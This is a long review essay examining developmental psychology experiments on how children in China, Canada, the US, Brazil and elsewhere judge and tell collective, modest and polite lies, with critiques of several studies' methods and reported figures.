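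Concealed wrongdoing explains why Chinese children would be strict about these lies, but not why they would be stricter than American children. In 1997, Chinese and Canadian children had condemned lies about misdeeds to a similar degree. Part of the reason for the difference may be that American children particularly dislike telling on their peers, which could make them lenient about a child who covers for a team that cheated in a school contest. Arruda and Souza describe an experiment by Loke, Heyman and colleagues (2014), in which Japanese and American children agreed that a child should tell the teacher if a classmate stole money, but Japanese children were more in favour of reporting minor offences, such as bringing the wrong materials to class. The Canadian results from 2007 cannot test the explanation about telling on peers, because those stories did not involve cheating.

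Sweet and colleagues also acknowledged that rural Chinese children might have answered differently from their participants, who lived in a city where Western influence was growing. But that influence should have made the Chinese children's ratings more like the American ones, so it probably doesn't explain why the urban Chinese children were stricter than the Americans.

Age may also matter. In the 2022 questionnaire by O'Connor and colleagues, Chinese adults judged lies about theft and an affair less harshly than Canadian adults did, so strictness about covering up wrongdoing can't be a feature of Chinese culture at every age and for every offence.

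A better test would change only one detail of a story. Suppose the captain of the opposing tug-of-war team asks a girl whether her team has a secret, and she says "no". In one version, her team has slipped in two extra players. In the other, it has practised a clever but legal way of gripping the rope. The lie, the listener and the benefit to her team are the same, but only the first version hides wrongdoing. If Chinese children judged the lie about the grip less harshly than American children did, and the lie about the extra players more harshly, the wrongdoing would explain the reversal. If they judged both lies more harshly, something else would have to explain it, perhaps a difference between American and Canadian children.

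The story experiments don't show that Chinese children would own up if their own team cheated. Researchers have tested how children behave separately, including with a staged chess contest in China. In *Lying to Conceal a Group Transgression in Middle to Late Childhood*, Evans, Dykstra and colleagues (2021) had group leaders encourage 408 children to inflate their group's score, and 83% lied to conceal the cheating.

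### The same dilemmas in Brazil

A comparison of two countries doesn't show that they are opposite ends of a scale, with every other country somewhere between. Evidence from other countries is limited. In *Cultural differences and moral evaluations of lie- and truth-telling*, Shohoudi Mojdehi (2019) had children in Canada and Iran rate stories, some of which involved collective lies, and Arruda and Souza used the 2007 dilemmas in Brazil.

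Arruda and Souza's 97 participants attended two public schools that served middle-class families in a town in São Paulo state. They were in second, fourth or sixth grade, and most were between seven and twelve years old. One of the original stories involved singing in a choir, which is uncommon in Brazilian public schools, so Arruda and Souza replaced the choir with dodgeball. Fifty children chose between the group and a friend, and the other 47 between the group and themselves.

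Arruda and Souza expected Brazilian children to lie for themselves or their friends, partly because of the *jeitinho brasileiro*, a widely accepted habit of getting round rules through improvisation and personal warmth. As expected, children told more lies for a friend than for the group, and the difference was large (an effect size of about 0.5, measured as a correlation). But when the choice was between the group and themselves, they told few lies for either, and about the same number for each.

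The totals show how differently the children treated the two situations. A child who tossed a coin to decide whether to lie in each of the four stories would have a 37.5% chance of lying exactly twice and about a 6% chance of never lying.

| Number of lies in four stories | Group or friend (50 children) | Group or self (47 children) | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 32% | 6% |
| Exactly two | 60% | 34% | 37.5% |
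| Four | 6% | 2% | 6% |

A child who always takes the same side tells exactly two lies. So when a friend was involved, many children were probably deciding whom to help and then saying whatever that required. When their own interests were involved, almost a third told the truth every time, even if it hurt them or the group. Children may find it easier to excuse a lie for a friend than one that looks selfish.

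Arruda and Souza contrast their results with those from both China and Canada, but the Canadian results differ only in part. Canadian children, like the Brazilians, told more lies for a friend than for the group, but they also put themselves ahead of the group, which the Brazilians did not. No Brazilian child had to choose between a friend and herself, so the claim that friends came before self-interest depends on comparing two different sets of children.

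The study gives little information about age differences. The only hint of one was between fourth and sixth graders in one of the two conditions. The results section links it to lies for the group, but the discussion links it to lies for a friend. With only 14 fourth graders and 18 sixth graders in that condition, the evidence would be weak either way.

The Brazilian results are more useful as a warning about the labels "collectivist" and "individualist". These experiments count a friend as an individual, so they score a child who lies for a friend as individualist. But loyalty to a friend is also a tie to another person, and it can require the child to give something up. This fits Arruda and Souza's finding that their participants matched neither label well. A Canadian child who tells Guilherme about the soccer team may be just as loyal as a Chinese child who keeps quiet, but to someone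 else.

### How far the usual claim holds

Saying that Chinese children "accept" lies for the group could mean that they would tell such lies, judge them less harshly than other children do, or consider them good, and the evidence differs for each claim.

| Study | Participants | What the Chinese participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Fu, Xu and colleagues, Experiments 1 and 2 | China and Canada, ages 7 to 11 | Chose the group's side more than Canadian children did |
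| Fu, Xu and colleagues, Experiments 3 and 4 | China and Canada, ages 7 to 11 | Condemned lies for the group less than lies for an individual |
| Dmytro and colleagues | China and Canada, ages 8 to 16 | Condemned lies for the group less than Canadian children did |
| *Moral Evaluations of Lying for One's Own Group* | China only, ages 9 to 17 | Condemned lies for the group less at 17 than when younger |
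| Sweet and colleagues | China and the US, ages 7 to 11 | Judged lies about a team's cheating less favourably than American children did |

Only Experiments 1 and 2 show Chinese children favouring the lie itself, and in both the alternative was a truth that harmed their group. The children called modesty lies good, but none of the ratings shows them saying the same of a collective lie. The American children may likewise have minded the lies about cheating less without approving of them.

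The agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than the table's five rows suggest. Genyue Fu and Kang Lee co-wrote every paper in the table, and the publication list in Cameron Child and Teen Studies' *Cross-cultural studies of veracity* shows that Catherine Ann Cameron, a Canadian psychologist, worked with them on all but the 2010 paper. Shared methods make the results easier to compare, but an unnoticed quirk in how these researchers write their stories could affect several studies.

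When a group has done nothing wrong, Chinese schoolchildren are more willing than Canadian ones to let a friend or themselves lose out for the group, and they object less to lies that help it. This pattern does not extend to a team that has cheated.

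## What children do when they can lie

Children have nothing at stake when they judge a story about a cheating team. In *Lying in the Name of the Collective Good*, Fu, Evans, Wang and Lee (2008) put Chinese children aged seven, nine and eleven in that situation themselves. Their group broke the rules when it selected players for a chess team, and when the children were later questioned, they could admit the cheating or hide it.

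Older children were more inclined to lie for the group than younger ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the harsh ratings Sweet and colleagues collected in China, since a child can condemn a lie and still tell it when her team is in trouble. The chess experiment had no American group, so it can't show whether Chinese children cover for cheats more or less often than others.

The children in the chess experiment also judged lies and truths that served either a group or the person telling them. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior* reports a statistical model that included all four sets of judgments. Only the judgments of lies for the group were related to whether a child lied about the chess team.

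The children's lying seems to be linked to their view of lying for a group rather than to a general tolerance of lying, since their judgments of selfish lies were not related to whether they lied. This link doesn't show that the view caused the lie, because a child who has just lied for her team has a reason to judge kindly people who do the same.

Lying about a group's cheating can also protect the liar, who belongs to the group and may share the blame. In their staged contest, Evans and colleagues randomly assigned groups to take a more active or more passive part in the cheating, then interviewed each child alone. Children who admitted the cheating mostly blamed others for it, so their honesty harmed the group more than it harmed them. A child who keeps quiet in such an interview may be loyal, afraid of getting into trouble, or both.

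### Tidying the teacher's office

Fear of punishment is a less likely motive when the child has done something good. Fu, Heyman and colleagues (*Learning to Be Unsung Heroes*, 2016) staged a situation much like the story of Alex and the tidy classroom. They had 378 children aged seven to eleven, some in China and some in Canada, clean a teacher's messy office while she was away. They then observed what the children told her when she came back.

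Older children in China were more likely than younger ones to falsely deny having done the cleaning, but in Canada denials did not become more common with age. The 1997 ratings of Alex's denial had shown a similar pattern.

This result shows how denial changed with age, but not how often children in each country denied the deed. Some Canadian children of every age may have denied it, as long as the eleven-year-olds did so about as often as the seven-year-olds.

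*No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of the social costs of doing good, describes the same experiment slightly differently. According to the review, children's tendency to avoid praise grew with age generally, and grew more among the Chinese children. If so, Chinese culture would be strengthening a tendency that Canadian children also develop. But Fu and colleagues report the increase only for the Chinese children, and their account of their own data should carry more weight.

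Judgments seem to shift with age outside China too. The review also describes an experiment with Japanese and American children aged seven to eleven. In both countries, older children approved more of people who lied modestly about their good deeds, but only the Japanese children tended to disapprove of people who truthfully accepted the praise. In the 1997 experiment, Canadian children's ratings of the denial also rose with age but stayed negative. Perhaps children start making modest denials only once they approve of them, rather than just disapproving less. Or they may also have to feel that claiming the credit would be wrong. Either explanation would fit a rise in denials among the Chinese children alone.

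Among the Chinese children, ratings of modesty lies predicted who denied the cleaning. Fu and colleagues call this a unique prediction, meaning that the ratings added information that their other measures did not. This link helps rule out the explanation that the children were simply nervous about having touched a teacher's belongings. Nervousness could make a child deny everything, but it wouldn't obviously make her approve of modesty lies in a story.

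It is less clear that the teacher was deceived. If she finds her office clean and a child standing in it, she can probably guess who cleaned it. The child may then lose no credit by denying it, and may even gain some by seeming modest as well as helpful. This reading fits with how Fu and colleagues treat the behaviour, as a way of managing one's reputation. They also limit their conclusion to how children talk to people in authority. Children might well admit the same good deed to their friends.

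### Lies that pay the person deceived

Both of these experiments involved schoolchildren. The 2025 experiment by Dan Kang and colleagues tested whether four- and five-year-olds already lie more readily when someone else benefits. The 96 children came from one kindergarten in central China. Each child hid prizes in a red or a green box while a partner of the same age and sex looked away. When the partner asked where the prizes were, the child pointed to a box, and the partner had to open it.

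Every child played four rounds of a solo game, with one prize, and four rounds of a joint game, with two.

| What the child does | Solo game | Joint game |
|---|---|---|
| Points to the empty box | The child wins a prize | Both children win a prize |
| Points to the right box | The partner wins a prize | Nobody wins |

On average, children lied in 2.67 of the four joint rounds (about 67%) and 2.04 of the four solo rounds (about 51%). Four- and five-year-olds did not differ significantly.

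The liar wins one prize in either game, so the games differ only in what happens to the partner. A child who wanted only prizes for herself would lie in all eight rounds, while a child who cared only about her partner would lie in every joint round and never in a solo one. The 0.63-lie gap therefore measures something like kindness or fairness towards one other child, more than the collectivism that Kang and colleagues see in it.

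The children may not have needed to deceive anyone. A partner who understood the joint game would hope for a wrong answer. If both children know this, they can treat the pointing as a move in the game, as card players treat a bluff. Under the traditional definition of lying, the child lies only if she wants her partner to believe that the prizes are in the empty box.

Some of the figures in the paper contradict each other. Kang and colleagues report that both four- and five-year-olds lied significantly more often than chance in the solo game, where a child pointing at random would average two lies. But the two groups were the same size and together averaged 2.04, and their scores varied too much for both groups to be significantly above two. Also, averaging the results for the two games gives 2.36 lies per game, while averaging those for the two age groups gives 2.57, even though both cover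 the same rounds. The children may well have lied more in the joint game, but the size of the difference is doubtful.

Two months later, the same children watched videos in which one toy rabbit misled another in each version of the game. They said whether the rabbit had lied and whether it had told the truth, and their labelling counted as correct only if both answers were right. They labelled the false answer correctly more often in the solo version than in the joint one. On the usual scale from −3 to +3, they rated it −1.02 on average in the solo version and +2.66 in the joint version.

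Taken literally, the second rating is close to "very good". That is much more favorable than any rating in the 2007 experiments, where lies for a group left somebody worse off.

The exact ratings are no more reliable than the counts of lies. The reported spread around the average of +2.66 is wider than is possible on a scale that ends at +3. The labelling averages are 4.29 and 2.77, although a child could score only 0 or 1. These numbers support little beyond the claim that children rated the lie that helped both rabbits more favourably.

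Kang and colleagues tested children only in China, so they couldn't check whether the preference for mutually profitable lies is specific to China. A similar result from Kazakhstan gives some reason to doubt that it is. In *Collaborative Dishonesty*, Abuova, Tietz and Grueneisen (2025) gave six- to eight-year-olds a game in which cheating benefited either the child alone or both the child and a partner. The children were more likely to cheat when both would gain.

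Upbringing still made a difference there, since Russian-speaking children cheated less than Kazakh-speaking ones. The parallel with China is loose, because a child can cheat at a game without lying. Kazakhstan is also not an obvious example of an individualist culture. If Canadian preschoolers played the Chinese game and their lying increased as much in the joint rounds as the Chinese children's did, that would be better evidence that the effect has little to do with collectivism.

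### Polite lies on a video call

Psychologists have also compared the behavior of children of Chinese and European descent living in the same country. In *Prosocial lie-telling in preschoolers*, Roksana Dobrin-De Grace and Lili Ma tested 45 Chinese Canadian and 49 European Canadian children aged four and five. The Chinese Canadian children's families mainly spoke Mandarin or Cantonese at home.

The tests were about politeness. During a video call, a researcher turned off her camera, smeared lipstick on her chin, and came back to ask the child whether she looked okay. She told some children she was asking because of a photo, and others that she was about to join a big online party with friends and family. Dobrin-De Grace and Ma expected more honesty before the party, because speaking up could save her from embarrassment.

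| Children who said she looked okay | For a photo | For a party |
|---|---|---|
| European Canadian | 88% | 83% |
| Chinese Canadian | 71% | 87% |

Overall, 84% of the children said that she looked okay, and neither the child's background nor the reason for asking made a significant difference. Dobrin-De Grace and Ma had predicted that the Chinese Canadian children would lie more, but in the photo version they lied somewhat less.

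Each percentage comes from fewer than thirty children, so the comparisons could easily have missed a real difference. In the photo version, the results are compatible with Chinese Canadian children having anywhere from one-twentieth to about twice the European Canadian children's odds of lying.

In a second task, the researcher showed the child two pairs of drawings and each time said she preferred the worse one. Children agreed with her 57% of the time, again with no significant difference between the two backgrounds. This is a less reliable measure of lying, because a child who agrees may really prefer that drawing. Dobrin-De Grace and Ma had asked 16 other children which drawing in each pair was better, and two picked the supposedly worse one. The drawings had to be fairly close in quality, since a child might have taken a question about an obviously terrible picture as a joke.

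The experiment was also a weak test of how collectivism affects children, because the two groups of parents were about equally collectivist. The Chinese Canadian parents scored only slightly higher on two measures of collectivism, 6.59 against 6.40 and 7.52 against 7.42, and neither difference was significant. They scored clearly higher on a kind of *individualism* that accepts rank and hierarchy (5.10 against 4.03).

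Parenting style predicted whether children told polite lies better than the parents' ethnicity did. In both tasks, children who told them tended to have parents who were both warm and demanding. Praising a drawing or overlooking a smudge is ordinary good manners in Canada, so a Chinese upbringing may not make children much more likely to do it. Modesty lies are different, because Canadian adults are less strict about disclaiming credit.

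### From judging to doing

Dobrin-De Grace and Ma suggest a general reason why culture might affect judgments more than conduct. People usually judge a lie as observers, after someone else has told it, whereas a person deciding whether to lie does so beforehand and is more likely to have her own interests at risk.

The same children played the game and judged the rabbits, so Kang and colleagues could test the connection child by child. They also asked the children which box they would point to if they were the rabbit. The next table gives the correlation between each answer and the number of lies the child told in the matching game. A correlation of 0 means the answer does not help predict a child's lies, and 1 means the two rise together perfectly.

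| The child's answer about the rabbit | Solo game | Joint game |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it lied (labelling) | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| How good or bad its statement was (rating) | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Whether the child would do the same | 0.19 | 0.37 |

How children labelled and rated statements did not predict whether they lied. Their predictions about their own behavior were more closely related to lying, but the correlation was statistically significant only in the joint game, where it accounted for just about 14% of the variation.

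Kang and colleagues think children are franker about what they would do in the joint game. A child knows that adults disapprove of selfish lies, so she says she would point to the right box, but gives in to the prize when she plays. She has no such reason to hide her intentions when the lie helps both players. That is plausible, but with only 96 children, the gap between 0.19 and 0.37 could easily be due to chance. The children also made their predictions two months after playing the game. The researchers checked that they had forgotten it, but a child who has played one way may choose the same way again, even if she can't remember the first time.

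In the chess and office experiments, which involved children between seven and eleven, children's ratings predicted whether they lied. The forbidden-toy experiment by Talwar and colleagues involved children aged three to seven and found no link between what they said about a lie and whether they told one. Together, these experiments suggest that children's conduct starts to follow their judgment during the primary school years.

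The kind of lie, rather than age, might explain the difference, since the forbidden toy and the solo game tempted children to lie for themselves, while the older children had a group to protect or a good deed to hide. But the joint game also gave children an unselfish reason to lie, and their ratings did not predict who would do so. A lack of variety in the answers may also have contributed. If nearly every preschooler rated the joint lie as very good, the ratings could not separate the children who lied often from those who seldom did. Researchers would need to give preschoolers and eleven-year-olds the same task to find out whether age is responsible.

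Comparisons between countries are scarcer than the number of experiments suggests.

| Experiment | Where the children lived | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fu, Evans, Wang and Lee | China | Hide their group's cheating |
| Fu, Heyman and colleagues | China and Canada | Deny a good deed |
| Kang and colleagues | China | Mislead a partner for a prize |
| Dobrin-De Grace and Ma | Canada | Tell a polite lie |
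| Abuova and colleagues | Kazakhstan | Cheat at a game |

Only the office experiment compares what children did in two countries. Kang and colleagues also cite a comparison of the "lying behavior" of 77 Australian and 79 Singaporean children, but the differences they describe are in how the children rated lies. Australian children rated selfish lies higher than Singaporean children did, and rated lies told to help others lower.

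Chinese and Canadian children differ in how they act when they can tell a modesty lie, as well as in what they praise. The evidence that they would also act differently when they could tell a collective lie still comes from the 2007 dilemmas, in which children only said what they would do.

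## Choosing between an honest person and a modest liar

Children can rate a modest denial highly and still prefer honest people as friends, so researchers also need to make them choose between an honest person and a liar. In their 2026 experiments, Ma and colleagues showed Chinese participants the two side by side and asked questions such as which one was friendlier and whose name for an unfamiliar object they would use.

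Ma and colleagues tested 173 children aged 5 to 11 and 98 college students. They registered their plans before collecting the data, but later switched to a statistical model better suited to repeated answers from the same person.

### Two pupils with the same score

In the boasting story (Study 1A), two pupils take a test in which they must name four objects. Each gets two right, while all their classmates get four. One pupil tells the classmates her real score, and the other claims she got all four. The same participants then heard the modesty story (Study 1B), about two new pupils who also each get two right, but whose classmates get none. One pupil reports her real score, and the other tells a modesty lie, saying she got everything wrong.

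People who have just heard about a boaster might judge someone who hides her success more kindly. In Study 2, Ma and colleagues therefore told only the modesty story to a new group of 76 children and 49 adults.

The adults judged adult characters instead of pupils. The researchers dropped anyone who still mixed up what the two characters had said after hearing the story three times. Ma and colleagues recruited 108 children for Study 1 and report excluding three, but analysed only 97, which leaves eight unaccounted for.

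Participants made four choices in each of four areas. For warmth, they said who was friendlier, warmer, more sincere and more good-natured. For competence, they said who was more efficient, intelligent, competent and capable. For company, they chose whom they would rather read with, play with, and share a secret or a snack with. For learning, the characters gave different made-up names to four unfamiliar objects, and participants chose whose name to use.

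The warmth questions favored the honest character, because a truth-teller is almost by definition more "sincere" than a liar. The competence questions had no obvious right answer, since both characters had the same score.

Participants then said which character deserved more praise and which one other people would like more.

| Question | Children who chose the truth-teller | Adults who chose the truth-teller |
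|---|---|---|
| Boasting story: deserves more praise | 99% | 88% |
| Boasting story: others would like more | 99% | 82% |
| Modesty story: deserves more praise | 69% | 51% |
| Modesty story: others would like more | 64% | 37% |
| Modesty story, new participants: deserves more praise | 58% | 63% |
| Modesty story, new participants: others would like more | 59% | 59% |

Almost everyone sided against the boaster. In the modesty story, the children in Study 1B still favoured the truth-teller, but the adults' answers did not differ significantly from an even split. In Study 2, neither the children's nor the adults' answers differed significantly from an even split. The share of children favouring the truth-teller fell from 69% in Study 1B to 58% in Study 2, a drop small enough to be chance.

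The adults' predictions about who would be liked changed more. After hearing about the boaster, 18 of 49 chose the truth-teller, compared with 29 of 49 who had heard only the modesty story. With so many comparisons, one difference of that size isn't surprising, but it fits the worry that hearing about a boaster makes the next liar look better.

On the sixteen main choices, participants overall still preferred the truth-teller. The next table converts the odds from Study 1 into the chance that a typical participant would choose her. These chances are estimates from the statistical model, not headcounts.

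| Subject | Truth-teller over boaster | Truth-teller over modest liar |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 94% | 65% |
| Competence | 83% | 70% |
| Company | 94% | 87% |
| Learning | 82% | 72% |

The honest person lost most of their advantage on warmth but surprisingly little on company. Study 2 found a similar figure for warmth, 67%, and its results for the other three topics did not differ significantly from Study 1B's.

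### Those who thought the liar was more modest

After all these choices, the researchers asked which character had not told the truth and which was more modest. In Study 1B, 84% of participants correctly identified the liar, and 67% said she was the more modest character (90% of adults but only 56% of children).

Participants who named the liar as more modest were much less likely than the others to choose the truth-teller on all four measures. Those who correctly identified who had lied were more likely to choose the truth-teller on warmth, competence and company, but not significantly so on learning. Study 2 supported this pattern.

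Ma and colleagues call the preference for honesty "attenuated" among people who recognised the modesty. For the children in Study 1B, that word is probably too mild. The coefficients of their model imply roughly these chances for a typical child of average age:

| Subject | Chose the truth-teller, if she had named the truth-teller as more modest | Chose the truth-teller, if she had named the liar as more modest |
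|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 91% | 36% |
| Competence | 90% | 38% |
| Company | 99% | 26% |
| Learning | 87% | 57% |

Children who thought the liar was more modest apparently leaned towards her on everything except learning. So the overall preference for honesty combines a very strong preference in one group with a reversed preference in the other. It is unclear how firm the reversal is, because Ma and colleagues compared the two groups with each other but did not test whether either differed from an even split.

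Age made little difference among children who had named the liar as more modest. Among those who had named the truth-teller, each extra year of age multiplied the odds of choosing her as the warmer pupil by about 2.7. Older children in this group also had a stronger preference for her when judging competence and choosing whose company they would like. Ma and colleagues conclude that children value honesty more as they grow up unless they have also learned to recognise modesty.

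### What the children meant by "modest"

That conclusion assumes that children noticed the liar's modesty before coming to like her. But "modest" is a word of praise in China, and the children were asked to apply it after making eighteen choices between the same two pupils. A child who already liked the liar for some other reason could have called her modest as another compliment.

Some children may not have understood the word "modest". Only 42% of those in Study 1A said they knew what modesty meant, yet all of them then had to pick the more modest pupil. In the modesty story, 56% chose the liar, which is close to what guessing would produce. In the boasting story, 88% had answered correctly, but this is weak evidence that they understood the word. Almost every child thought the honest pupil in that story deserved more praise, so they could have answered correctly by applying any positive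 word to her.

Children were more likely than adults to call the truth-teller more competent than the boaster, even though the two had the same score. Ma and colleagues think this is because children let one good quality colour their view of a whole person.

The meanings of "friendly" and "modest" also overlap. Shi (2020) found that Chinese people see being friendly as a central feature of modesty, along with being polite, easygoing and authentic. "Friendlier" was one of the warmth questions, so a participant who calls the liar both friendlier and more modest may partly be giving the same answer twice. But someone who sees authenticity as part of modesty has a reason to call the truth-teller more modest.

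But some participants were clearly not using "modest" as general praise for the person they preferred. In Study 1B, 69% of the children thought the truth-teller deserved more praise, but only 44% called her more modest. So at least a quarter of the children thought the truth-teller deserved more praise but named the liar as more modest. By the same arithmetic, at least 41% of the adults did so.

The boasting story provides another, weaker check on whether children used "modest" only as a compliment. If they did, the dozen or so who called the boaster more modest should have been the ones who preferred her, but their answer to the modesty question did not predict their other choices. With so few children, the check could easily have missed a connection.

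The likeliest explanation is that most adults recognised modesty and weighed it against honesty, while some children did the same and others applied a word they only half understood to the character they preferred. The 56% is therefore a poor measure of how many children understood the modesty norm, and the large gap between the columns of the last table probably overstates how much that understanding changes a child's preferences.

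Asking about modesty first would help, but might also prompt children to value it. A better experiment would randomly assign children to hear one of two reasons for the lie. Half would hear that the liar hid her score so that her classmates wouldn't feel bad, and the other half that she wanted to avoid being asked for help. If the first group liked her more, the difference would have to come from the motive.

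### Why honesty did better than in the story ratings

The adults' choices are hard to reconcile with earlier ratings. In the 2001 experiment by Fu and colleagues, Chinese adults rated modest denials as good and honest claims as bad. People with those views should pick a modest liar over an honest person, but the adults in the 2026 study did not favour the liar for praise and generally preferred the truth-teller on the main questions.

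The comparison itself may be one reason. In the 1997 experiment, children rating Alex's denial compared it with their own idea of what a good pupil would say. When children instead see two pupils with identical scores, they notice that only one told the truth. Ma and colleagues suggest that side-by-side choices make people deliberate more, and that honesty is then the more obvious standard.

The questionnaire by O'Connor and colleagues offers some support. Its participants also had both the modest lie and the immodest truth in mind, and the Chinese adults did not mark down the immodest truth.

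The subject of the lie may matter as much as the format. Alex did something kind, and by denying it he showed that he hadn't done it for praise. Genyue Fu and Kang Lee describe this sort of unsung hero as a typical case of modesty in their review of the research, *Psychological and behavioral stability in a rapid changing society* (2024). The pupil who hid her test score wasn't turning down thanks for helping anyone. She also had little to boast about, since she got half the questions wrong, and some participants may have wondered why she was lying at all.

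Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not have seen the lie as clearly modest. They propose testing a more natural kind of modesty, in which someone truthfully admits an achievement but plays down her own part. That would be a useful experiment about modesty, but people would no longer have to choose between modesty and honesty.

The questions also differed. In 1997, children rated what Alex said, while in 2026 they judged what sort of person the liar was. Someone can approve of a lie and still see it as a sign that the speaker will lie again. This could explain why honesty still mattered so much when participants chose someone to share a secret or a snack with.

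The difference in audience is a less convincing explanation. Alex answered a teacher, whereas the test-takers spoke to classmates. But Fu and Lee report that Chinese children from cities, and those with professionally educated parents, thought less of immodest truths in public settings. Announcing a better score to classmates who all got zero seems like the kind of honesty children would dislike, so the change of audience should have hurt the truth-teller. It could have helped her only if children think they owe modesty mainly to adults in authority, which the office experiment did not settle.

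Age may account for part of the children's results, but it can't explain the adults'. The children in Study 1 averaged a little over eight, and the Chinese children in the 1997 study did not rate the denial as good until age nine.

Researchers could separate the effects of format and subject by swapping them. One group of children would choose between Alex and a pupil who admits to tidying the classroom, and another would rate the two test-takers separately. If the first group chose Alex, the good deed would matter more than the format. If the second group rated the modest test-taker above the honest one, the side-by-side choice would be the main reason she lost in 2026.

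### Whether people believe a modest liar

Bahar (2020), in *The Development of Trust Judgements About Lie-Tellers During Middle Childhood*, points out that researchers have more often asked children whether a lie was acceptable than whether they would trust the person who told it. For this master's thesis at Bilkent University in Ankara, 145 children aged seven, nine and eleven rated how much they trusted characters who had lied. The analysis covered lies told to avoid punishment, to avoid shame and to be polite. Children considered all three kinds of liar untrustworthy, though to different degrees, and older children trusted the polite liar less than younger ones did.

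Modesty seems to earn more trust in China. In *Modesty can promote trust*, Fengling Ma, Heyman and colleagues (2019) reported three experiments with 251 Chinese children aged 7 to 11. (Shaocong Ma, who led the 2026 experiments, is a different researcher.) The children judged people who lied out of modesty as more trustworthy than people who lied to stay out of trouble. In another experiment, they rated modest characters, but not immodest ones, as trustworthy. Characters gained trust only by playing down their own accomplishments, not a classmate's.

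This last result rules out the idea that children simply trust people who downplay achievements. They seem to give a speaker credit for being modest about her own.

Comparing modest liars with people who lie to escape punishment is a limited test of trust. Someone who lies to escape punishment has both deceived people and protected herself, so a modest liar can seem trustworthy by comparison without being anyone's first choice. Comparing a modest liar with an honest person is a stricter test, and only the 2026 experiments required a direct choice between those two.

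"Trustworthy" can also mean that a person is kind or that her statements are reliable. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, separated these two meanings in online games with adults. In one game, a sender saw the result of a coin toss and reported it to a receiver, who then had to name the result. If the receiver got it right, the sender earned $2 and the receiver nothing. If the receiver got it wrong, the sender earned $1.75 and the receiver $1. A lie that the receiver believed therefore cost the sender 25 cents and earned the receiver $1.

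Participants could then pass money to the sender, knowing it would grow but that the sender could keep it. They trusted a sender who had lied to benefit them more than one who had told the truth for selfish reasons. When Levine and Schweitzer varied honesty and motive independently, motive had a large effect on this kind of trust and lying had none.

The results changed when the game depended on whether a player's statement was true. Participants could rely on that statement or check it, and they were less willing to rely on someone who had told a kind lie.

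The parallel with modesty is loose, because those lies earned the listener money, while a modest liar's classmates gain little beyond not feeling outdone. Still, the children in Study 1B showed a similar split. Those who thought the liar was more modest tended to prefer her on warmth and company, where goodwill matters most, but leaned slightly towards the truth-teller when deciding whose word to use for learning.

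That choice is the closest Ma and colleagues came to asking whether people believe a modest liar about other things, but it tests this imperfectly. The liar had misreported her score, but modesty gave her no reason to misname an object, so a child could sensibly trust her about objects and distrust her about test results. The test in the story was also about naming objects, and both characters had done equally well on it. Participants still usually preferred the honest character's names.

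People who approve of a lie therefore don't always trust the liar. The adults in Study 1B split almost evenly over which character deserved more praise, but they were no less likely than the children to use the truth-teller's names for the objects. In China, a modesty lie seems to do little harm to the speaker's reputation for kindness, and may improve it, but people still have some reason to prefer an honest person's word.

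## How the difference is learned: parents, schools, migration and time

Canadian-born children of Chinese families judge modesty lies much as white Canadian children do. *Development of children's moral evaluations of modesty and self-promotion in diverse cultural settings* (Cameron, Lau, Fu and Lee, 2012) compared these Canadian-born children with others who had moved from China. Its results are the most direct evidence that children learn the modesty effect from the society around them.

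The participants were mainland Chinese, Chinese Canadian and white Canadian children aged seven to eleven. According to Fu and Lee's 2024 review, the Chinese Canadian children as a group still showed the modesty effect, but among those who had moved during childhood, it was weaker the younger they had been on arrival.

Ancestry can't explain this pattern, because all these children had Chinese ancestry. Parents can't fully explain it either, since the Canadian-born children also grew up in Chinese families. School, friends and television may have outweighed what they heard at home, or their parents may have changed after years in Canada. The second possibility is plausible because Chinese Canadian parents in Dobrin-De Grace and Ma's experiment on polite lies scored about the same on collectivism as European Canadian parents.

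Fu and Lee suggest that childhood may be a critical period for learning modesty. The results can also be explained without one, because among children of the same age, those who arrived in Canada younger have also lived there longer. An eleven-year-old who arrived at three has lived there for eight years, compared with two years for one who arrived at nine. The first child may answer like a Canadian because she left China before learning the modesty norm, or because she has had eight years to learn a different one. Adults who moved decades ago would be more informative, because after thirty years in Canada a few extra years should make little difference. A remaining gap between people who arrived at five and people who arrived at fifteen would point to a critical period.

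Fu and Lee say in their review that participants who migrated in adolescence or later resembled those in China, but nobody in a sample aged seven to eleven could have migrated that late. Either the sample included older people or the review uses "adolescence" loosely, so it is unclear at what age moving stops making a difference.

### Parents and audiences

Children also differ within China. In *Chinese children's moral evaluation of lies and truths*, Fu, Brunet and colleagues (2010) told children aged seven, nine and eleven about a pupil who does a good deed. A teacher then asks the pupil about it, either in private or in front of the class. The children rated modesty lies above immodest truths, and the gap widened with age.

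Children whose parents scored high on collectivism valued modesty lies more than children whose parents scored low. This is better evidence that collectivism affects these judgments than a comparison of two countries, which differ in many other ways. It is still only a correlation, and collectivist parents may also differ from others in their schooling or in where they live.

The result is hard to reconcile with the questionnaire by O'Connor and colleagues, in which adults' own collectivism scores did not predict their ratings of modesty lies. Perhaps collectivist parents teach modesty as good manners, and their children follow the rule without adopting the values behind it. The two questionnaires may also have measured different things.

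Children from rural areas, and those with at least one parent in a nonprofessional job, rated the immodest truth less positively when the pupil told it in front of the class. They may have disliked seeing a pupil raise herself above her classmates. They were not objecting to honesty itself, since the deed and the answer were the same whether or not she spoke in front of the class.

Fu and Lee's review attributes this reaction to the opposite groups: city children and children with professionally educated parents. The 2010 paper is the better authority on its own data. If it is right, the audience mattered most to the children who probably had a more traditional upbringing.

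Japanese children made a similar distinction. Heyman, Itakura and Lee (2010), in *Japanese and American Children's Reasoning about Accepting Credit for Prosocial Behavior*, tested 206 children aged seven to eleven in Japan and the United States. The Japanese children thought less of characters who admitted a good deed in public than of those who admitted it in private. They also viewed modesty lies more favourably overall than the American children did.

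Learning to be modest therefore involves learning when to be modest. Judgments of boasting and self-deprecation also depend on how well the speaker usually does, according to Kobe University's *Modesty and boastfulness* (2024), which describes research on children and adults. A top student who says she did badly may be judged differently from a struggling student who says the same.

### What schools teach

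Children may learn such a rule at school. Ma and colleagues describe a parable about boasting in the mainland's official textbook, which pupils read in third grade, when most are eight or nine. In the 1997 experiment, Chinese children's average rating of the modest denial turned from negative to positive between the ages of seven and nine.

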